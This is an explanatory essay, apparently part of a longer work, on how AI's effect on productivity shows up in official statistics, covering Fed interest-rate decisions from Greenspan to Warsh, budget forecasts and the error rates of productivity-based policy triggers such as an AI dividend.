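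The share of businesses using AI can rise or fall well before productivity does, but survey estimates of it depend on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and reported use almost doubled, according to TechInformed. A forecaster who had predicted a sudden jump of that size would have been right because the question changed.

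Time savings are a closer measure of productivity. The World Economic Forum cites a St. Louis Fed survey in which workers' reported savings from generative AI came to about 1.6 per cent of all working hours. If workers used all the saved time as productively as the rest of their hours, output per hour would rise by about 1.6 per cent. The savings are self-reported, so the real gain could be much smaller.

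*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* instead uses the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. This measure tracks what AI can do, whether or not businesses have adopted it. It is hard to tell when AI has reached 20 per cent, because no statistical agency publishes the share of tasks AI could automate and experts may disagree about what "readily" means.

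### How far a flat figure should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a disappointing figure should count. Take three views of AI's effect on US labour productivity growth over the next three years, with a baseline of 1.5 per cent:

- **Small effect:** AI adds 0.1 points, so expected published growth is 1.6 per cent.
- **Large but hidden effect:** AI will eventually add a full point, but most of it is unmeasured or delayed, so expected published growth is 1.8 per cent.
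- **Large, visible effect:** AI adds a full point and the statistics record it, so expected published growth is 2.5 per cent.

A result counts as flat if growth averages less than 2 per cent a year over three years. Annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.45 points, so the standard deviation of a three-year average is 1.45 ÷ √3 = 0.84 points. Under a bell-shaped distribution, the probability of a flat result is 68 per cent if the effect is small, 59 per cent if it is hidden and 28 per cent if it is visible.

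Someone who starts with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent should then calculate:

P(small effect, given a flat result) = (0.68 × 0.50) ÷ (0.68 × 0.50 + 0.59 × 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.20) = 59%

| | Before | After a flat result | After growth above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small effect | 50% | 59% | 37% |
| Large but hidden effect | 30% | 31% | 29% |
| Large, visible effect | 20% | 10% | 34% |

The flat result halves the probability of a large, visible effect but barely changes the relative probability of the other two cases. Someone who thought only those two were possible, and equally likely, would raise their probability of the small effect from 50 to 54 per cent.

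The last column matters because growth averaged 2.4 per cent in 2023–25. But if other causes, such as the end of labour hoarding, had raised the baseline by half a percentage point, growth above 2 per cent would be likely even if AI contributed little. The probability of a large, visible effect would then rise only from 20 to about 28 per cent.

People who expect a delayed effect should say when it will arrive. If they predict average growth of 2.5 per cent over the following five years, the chance of a flat result in that period is 22 per cent under their forecast, compared with 73 per cent if the effect is small. A second flat result would move the person who put the probability of a small effect at 54 per cent to about 79 per cent.

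Future productivity figures cannot test the view that AI's effect is permanently unmeasured, so testing it requires other evidence. For example, an independent count might show that government offices and in-house software teams are completing far more work per hour at the same quality. If that result had a 60 per cent chance under a large unmeasured effect and 20 per cent under a small one, it would cut the probability of a small effect from 54 to 28 per cent. One good count of this kind would be more informative than three more years of flat productivity data.

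## Using productivity data to trigger policy

Misreading productivity growth matters more when it affects policy than when it affects only a forecast, which can be corrected the next year. A central bank that misreads it may set interest rates too high, making mortgages more expensive than necessary, or too low, raising prices. Budget forecasters and AI policymakers can also make serious mistakes with the same figures. The risk is greatest with a policy trigger, a rule that starts or changes a policy when a published indicator crosses a set level, because a strict rule doesn't let officials question an unusual figure before acting on it.

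### Greenspan's doubts in 1996

Central banks watch productivity because it affects what labour costs per unit of output:

unit labour cost growth ≈ growth in hourly pay − labour productivity growth

If pay rises by 4 per cent and productivity by 1 per cent, unit labour costs rise by 3 per cent, and firms will probably raise their prices. If productivity grows by 2.5 per cent, the same pay rise increases unit labour costs by only 1.5 per cent.

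In 1996 several members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee wanted to raise interest rates because they feared that low unemployment would lead to inflation. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, thought productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed. He had told the committee in December 1995 that "the data are lousy", according to the meeting transcripts examined in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010). Businesses were telling him that computers had changed how they worked. Pay and profit margins were both rising, yet prices weren't rising much, which suggested that output per hour was growing quickly.

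Greenspan had two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, examine the productivity data. The published figures showed productivity in unincorporated service businesses falling by about half a per cent a year for two decades, which they thought unlikely. According to Fortune (2026), Greenspan persuaded his colleagues in September 1996 to hold off on raising interest rates. Unemployment fell to 4 per cent by 2000 without a surge in inflation, and productivity boomed.

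Later revisions also supported him. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares three vintages of average productivity growth for 1989–95:

- September 1996: 0.89 per cent a year
- February 2000: 1.40 per cent
- June 2026: 1.51 per cent

Greenspan claimed both that the statistics understated productivity growth and that growth was speeding up. Corrado and Slifman's study supported the first claim but found no evidence of acceleration. Even the latest estimate for 1989–95 is close to the 1.4 per cent a year that Anderson and Kliesen give for the 1980s, so the revisions don't show that the boom had begun by 1995. Greenspan's evidence for an acceleration came from orders, profits and prices.

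The American Prospect objects that understated productivity growth doesn't by itself justify lower interest rates, because GDP growth must be understated too. Suppose official figures show output growing by 2.5 per cent, half a point faster than the economy can sustain. If both numbers are half a point too low, output is really growing by 3.0 per cent and the sustainable rate is 2.5, so the economy is still growing half a point too fast. (If the error comes from consumer price indexes, though, true inflation is also lower than reported, which is some reason to keep rates down.)

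Assuming that a long productivity decline must be a statistical error is also risky. The Minneapolis Fed's *Improving our understanding of productivity* lists construction, along with medical, legal and business services, among the industries whose falling measured productivity raised doubts in the 1990s. In construction, even the largest plausible corrections only turn the decline into roughly flat productivity.

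Greenspan's predecessor, Paul Volcker, had made a similar argument in the 1980s. He called the staff's forecast of 1 to 1.5 per cent trend growth "pessimistic", and other committee members cited a boom in electronics and companies' high hopes for new equipment. The staff refused to raise their forecast much, and the data eventually proved them right. The same caution made them slow to recognise faster growth in the 1990s. In February 1997 they lowered their estimate of trend growth from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent, and they did not raise it to 1.9 per cent until March 1999. A central banker who trusted business anecdotes over official data would have been wrong in the 1980s and right in the 1990s.

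Greenspan's decision was also easy to reverse. The Fed raised rates by a quarter of a point in March 1997, and by another 1.75 points between June 1999 and May 2000.

### AI and interest rates in 2026

Kevin Warsh made a similar case about AI before he became Fed chairman in 2026. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, he predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring the biggest productivity wave "of our lifetimes" and said the Fed should take the same leap of faith as it had under Greenspan, leaning towards cheaper borrowing. Several of his future colleagues disagreed. Derby (2026), in *Fed's Barr says central bank likely on hold for some time*, reported that Fed governor Michael Barr expected AI to raise productivity in the long run but said the boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

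One of Barr's reasons concerned the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. If AI makes investment more profitable, firms want to borrow more, and the neutral rate rises. Suppose the neutral rate is 3 per cent and the Fed's rate is 4 per cent. The Fed's rate is one point above neutral, so it restrains the economy. If AI raises the neutral rate to 3.5 per cent, the gap shrinks to half a point and the same Fed rate restrains the economy less. InvestmentNews' *Fed’s Barr signals patience on rates, warns AI boom could be inflationary* reports that Barr also worried about the energy demand from AI infrastructure.

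Austan Goolsbee, the Chicago Fed president and co-author of the construction study, thinks the right response depends on whether people expect the productivity gains. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) describes his comparison of 1995 with 1999. A surprise gain, as in 1995, increases supply before people have time to spend more. If everyone expects the gain, as in 1999, firms invest and households spend in advance, so demand rises first and pushes up prices. Fed staff made a similar argument at the time. In their simulations, raising productivity growth by one percentage point for ten years reduced inflation only temporarily, partly because pay soon caught up.

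Commentators disagreed about which policy mistake would be worse. Kedia (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*, warned that treating AI as a guaranteed cure for inflation could lead to premature rate cuts. The Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth* warned that underestimating the economy's capacity would stifle investment that was expanding that capacity.

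In office, Warsh has been more cautious. In his August speech at Jackson Hole, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), he asked whether AI would cause a significant and lasting rise in productivity, and if so when. He noted that the Fed can only infer what is happening on the supply side of the economy. He also rejected any mechanical rule for setting rates, and said that the findings of his new task force on productivity and jobs would not affect current decisions.

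In September, Fed chairman Warsh called productivity growth "strong" while announcing a quarter-point rate increase to 3.75–4 per cent (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*). Inflation was about 3.6 per cent, against the Fed's 2 per cent target. In November, vice chair Philip Jefferson said that the AI buildout was already raising demand and inflation, and that any relief from productivity would come only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). The causes that officials named included higher demand for chips, electricity and copper (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*).

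The December data revision shows why a strict rule would be a bad idea. When BLS raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6 to 4.9 per cent, its estimate of unit labour cost growth fell from −0.7 to −2.0 per cent. Both versions imply that hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.9 per cent, so the apparent improvement in unit labour costs came entirely from the productivity revision. Over four quarters, unit labour costs had risen by 1.8 per cent. Mutikani reported on the day of the revision that markets still expected the Fed to raise rates another quarter point the next day.

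### A wrong assumption in a budget forecast

Slower productivity growth reduces wages and profits, and therefore tax revenue, while much government spending continues regardless. According to the summary of Luck's study, each 0.1 percentage point of lost growth adds about $300 billion to US federal borrowing over ten years.

Suppose GDP and government debt are each $31 trillion. A forecaster expects GDP in current dollars to grow 4 per cent a year and debt to reach 120 per cent of GDP in ten years. Productivity then grows half a percentage point a year less than she assumed, while inflation and hours worked are as she expected.

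| After ten years | Forecast | Productivity growth 0.5 points lower |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $45.9 trillion | $43.7 trillion |
| Debt | $55.1 trillion | $56.6 trillion |
| Debt as a share of GDP | 120% | 129% |

The extra $1.5 trillion of borrowing accounts for about a third of the increase in the debt ratio. The rest comes from dividing the original debt by a smaller GDP.

If AI raises productivity growth, higher interest rates could cancel much of the benefit to the budget. In the forecast, debt averages about $43 trillion over the decade. Raising the interest rate on all of it by 0.1 percentage points would cost the government about $430 billion over ten years, more than the $300 billion it gains from 0.1 points of productivity growth. The true cost would be lower because old debt keeps its old rate until it matures. Still, a budget forecast that includes AI's productivity gains but leaves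 out its effect on interest rates is too optimistic.

Budget forecasters have less reason than central bankers to correct for effects the statistics miss, because governments tax dollar amounts. The imaginary translation agency owed the same tax whether statisticians counted its price rise as inflation or as better quality, and nobody pays tax on the time a free chatbot saves at home. Adding such gains to a revenue forecast would be a mistake. The Nvidia gap is different, because the government can tax Nvidia's American profits even though GDP leaves out much of the value behind them.

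A consumer price index that overstates inflation also costs the government money, because US pensions rise with the index. An error of 0.3 percentage points a year would make payments about 3 per cent too high after ten years.

### Which thresholds people have proposed

AI companies' proposals for automatic worker support have focused on jobs. OpenAI's 2026 paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggests increases in unemployment benefits, wage insurance and cash assistance that would start when measures of AI displacement cross preset levels and end as conditions improve. It leaves policymakers to choose the measures and levels. In a 2025 policy paper, Anthropic grouped its ideas by how disruptive AI might turn out to be, from worker training in almost any case to new sources of tax revenue in the most extreme ones. The paper set no numerical threshold for moving from one group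 to the next.

More precise triggers exist outside these papers. US law already extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high and rising. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the government send payments to households when unemployment rises by a set amount. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause," under which an AI company would commit to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

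| Trigger | What it starts | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Temporary support for workers | AI displacement, measure and level not yet set |
| US extended benefits | Up to 13 more weeks of benefits | State's insured unemployment rate at least 5% and at least 120% of its average in the previous two years |
| Sahm | Payments to households | Three-month average unemployment 0.5 points above its low of the past year |
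| Windfall clause | Donations by AI companies | A company's profits as a share of world output |

None of the four uses productivity, which is sensible for worker support. In the example of the law office whose customers switched to AI-written wills, the lawyers' hours fell by 40 per cent but measured output per hour stayed at $200, so a productivity trigger would never have fired. In another industry, productivity could double while employment grew, and the trigger would fund support that few people needed.

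Employment triggers can also give false alarms. Unemployment crossed Sahm's threshold in the summer of 2024, partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work, but no recession followed. Her plan would have paid out about 0.7 per cent of GDP, or roughly $200 billion.

A productivity trigger makes more sense for a policy that distributes gains, such as a dividend paid to every citizen once AI has made the country richer. Even then, the trigger has to work with very noisy data.

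### How often a 3 per cent trigger would be wrong

Suppose a law starts paying a dividend when annual productivity growth exceeds 3 per cent. Annual growth varies around its true average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If nothing unusual is happening and true growth averages 2 per cent, the chance of a false alarm in any one year is

P(Z > (3 − 2) ÷ 1.5) = 25%

where Z follows a standard bell curve. If AI has raised true growth to 3.5 per cent, the chance of missing it is

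P(Z < (3 − 3.5) ÷ 1.5) = 37%

The legislature could instead require growth above 3 per cent for two years running. If the years are independent, the chance of a false alarm in any given pair of years falls to 0.25² ≈ 6 per cent, but the chance of detecting a real acceleration also falls, to 0.63² ≈ 40 per cent.

If the statistics understate growth by 0.3 percentage points, about the size of Epoch AI's estimate of the Nvidia gap, true growth of 2 per cent appears as 1.7 per cent, and 3.5 per cent appears as 3.2 per cent.

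| Rule | False alarms | Accelerations caught | False alarms, growth understated | Accelerations caught, growth understated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year above 3% | 25% | 63% | 19% | 55% |
| Two years running above 3% | 6% | 40% | 4% | 31% |
| Two-year average above 3% | 17% | 68% | 11% | 57% |
| Three-year average above 3% | 12% | 72% | 7% | 59% |

If the statistics always understate productivity growth by the same amount, the trigger fires less often, and lowering the threshold to 2.7 per cent would correct the error exactly. An error that appears only when AI is booming is harder to correct. The one-year rule then still raises false alarms 25 per cent of the time but catches only 55 per cent of accelerations. Lowering the threshold to 2.7 per cent brings the share of accelerations caught back to 63 per cent but raises the false alarm rate to 32 per cent.

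A multi-year average gives fewer false alarms and catches more accelerations than the one-year rule, but it requires waiting another year or two. Compared with requiring high growth two years in a row, a two-year average gives more false alarms but catches far more accelerations, because one excellent year can make up for a mediocre one.

The rates in the table also understate the risk of a false alarm, because a government would apply the rule every year. Over ten years of true 2 per cent growth, the one-year rule would have a 95 per cent chance of triggering at least once, and the two-years-running rule a 39 per cent chance. Applying the rule every year also raises the chance of detecting a real acceleration. If true growth stayed at 3.5 per cent, the two-years-running rule would have a 78 per cent chance of detecting it within five years.

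Based on past US data, a one-year productivity trigger would have paid an AI dividend in 2020, during the pandemic. It would not have paid one in 2023, 2024 or 2025, though 2024 came close.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost in delay | Cost in discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Several indicators | Little, unless one is slow | Someone must choose and weight them |
| Revised data | Months to years | None |
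| Graduated response | None | None once the scale is law |
| Reversible measures | None at the start | Someone may have to decide when to stop |
| Expert review | Weeks to months | A great deal |

**Several indicators.** A law could require a second indicator to cross a threshold before any payments start. If that indicator had the same error rates as productivity and its errors were independent, requiring both would give a false alarm rate of 6 per cent and catch 40 per cent of accelerations. Those are the same rates as requiring productivity to cross its threshold two years running, but the policy would start a year sooner. If either indicator could start the policy, it would catch 86 per cent of accelerations, but the false alarm rate would rise to 44 per cent. Independent indicators are hard to find because a recession or an error in counting workers affects many indicators at once.

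**Revised data.** Waiting for BLS's third estimate helps surprisingly little when the trigger uses growth over four quarters. Adding the 0.32-point standard deviation of those revisions to the ordinary variation in growth gives

√(1.5² + 0.32²) = 1.53

which raises the false-alarm rate from 25.2 to 25.7 per cent. Most of the noise is real variation in growth, which no revision removes. Waiting five years for more complete revisions would make the trigger useless to someone who has just lost a job. The law should name the series and vintage in any case, for the same reasons as a forecast question.

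The government could increase the dividend steadily from zero at 2 per cent growth to the full amount at 4, instead of paying nothing at 2.9 per cent and everything at 3.1. A revision from 2.9 to 3.1 would then raise the payment from 45 to 55 per cent of the maximum. This doesn't save money on average. When true growth is 2 per cent, the graduated scale pays an average of 27 per cent of the full dividend, compared with 25 per cent for the one-year trigger. But it replaces occasional large mistakes with frequent small ones and gives officials and lobbyists less reason to fight over a tenth of a point.

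The Fed can correct a mistaken rate decision at its next meeting, usually about six weeks later. A temporary benefit can also be reversed, but an automatic rule will sometimes end it by mistake. If true growth is 3.5 per cent and the one-year rule decides each year's dividend afresh, payments will stop in 37 per cent of years even though true growth hasn't fallen. Households can't plan around such a benefit, and companies may postpone profits to avoid a tax they expect to disappear.

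A trigger could start an expert review instead of a policy. Reviewers would have recognised 2020 as a pandemic year, and could check whether productivity was rising in the industries that use AI. But they might be slow, biased or under political pressure. Careful, nonpartisan experts can also be wrong, as the Fed's staff were in 1997, when their estimate of trend growth was far too low.

A sensible design would use different rules for different policies. Support for people who lose their jobs should depend on job losses, start quickly and end gradually, because a few months of unnecessary benefits do less harm than a year without income. A permanent tax or dividend can wait for a three-year average of productivity data and a review.

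### Better data for these decisions

*Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) calls for statistical agencies to begin building AI satellite accounts now. A satellite account is a supplementary official table that tracks one activity without changing headline GDP. An AI account could bring together data centres, chips, model development and AI services, which the main accounts spread over several industries. Agencies could also use it to test a new price index for AI without affecting any policy tied to the headline figures.

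BEA's promised experimental statistics are a step in this direction, but they will measure only how much producing AI adds to the economy. Arora lists two other tasks for statistical agencies, which are measuring AI's effects on work and productivity and finding out who uses it. Because the new figures will cover neither, they would be a poor trigger for a productivity dividend.

The Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, has concentrated on the other two tasks. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, makes 11 recommendations for the group, most of which expand or link existing data. The most relevant to policy triggers are:

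- Ask about AI every year in the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, and more often in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey.
- Add AI questions to the monthly survey of job openings, hires and layoffs.
- Add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, to show which kinds of job are growing or shrinking.
- Link firms' answers about AI use to records of their employees.
- Arrange for AI companies to share usage data with statistical agencies.

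The layoff questions would be the most direct source for a displacement trigger, but they depend on an employer's own account of why it cut jobs. A company might blame AI for layoffs caused by a bad year, or leave AI out if mentioning it could trigger a new tax. Linking data on AI use to employment and productivity records would provide better evidence because researchers could compare similar firms before and after they adopted AI. This would take longer, and firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in ways the records don't show.

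The 11 recommendations would greatly improve the data on who uses AI and what happens to workers, but they would not improve the measurement of in-house software, and none of them concerns price indexes.

Goldschlag cites two congressional proposals as signs of agreement that measurement needs to improve: the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from Senator Jim Banks, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. A third, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Any proposal that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the next one.
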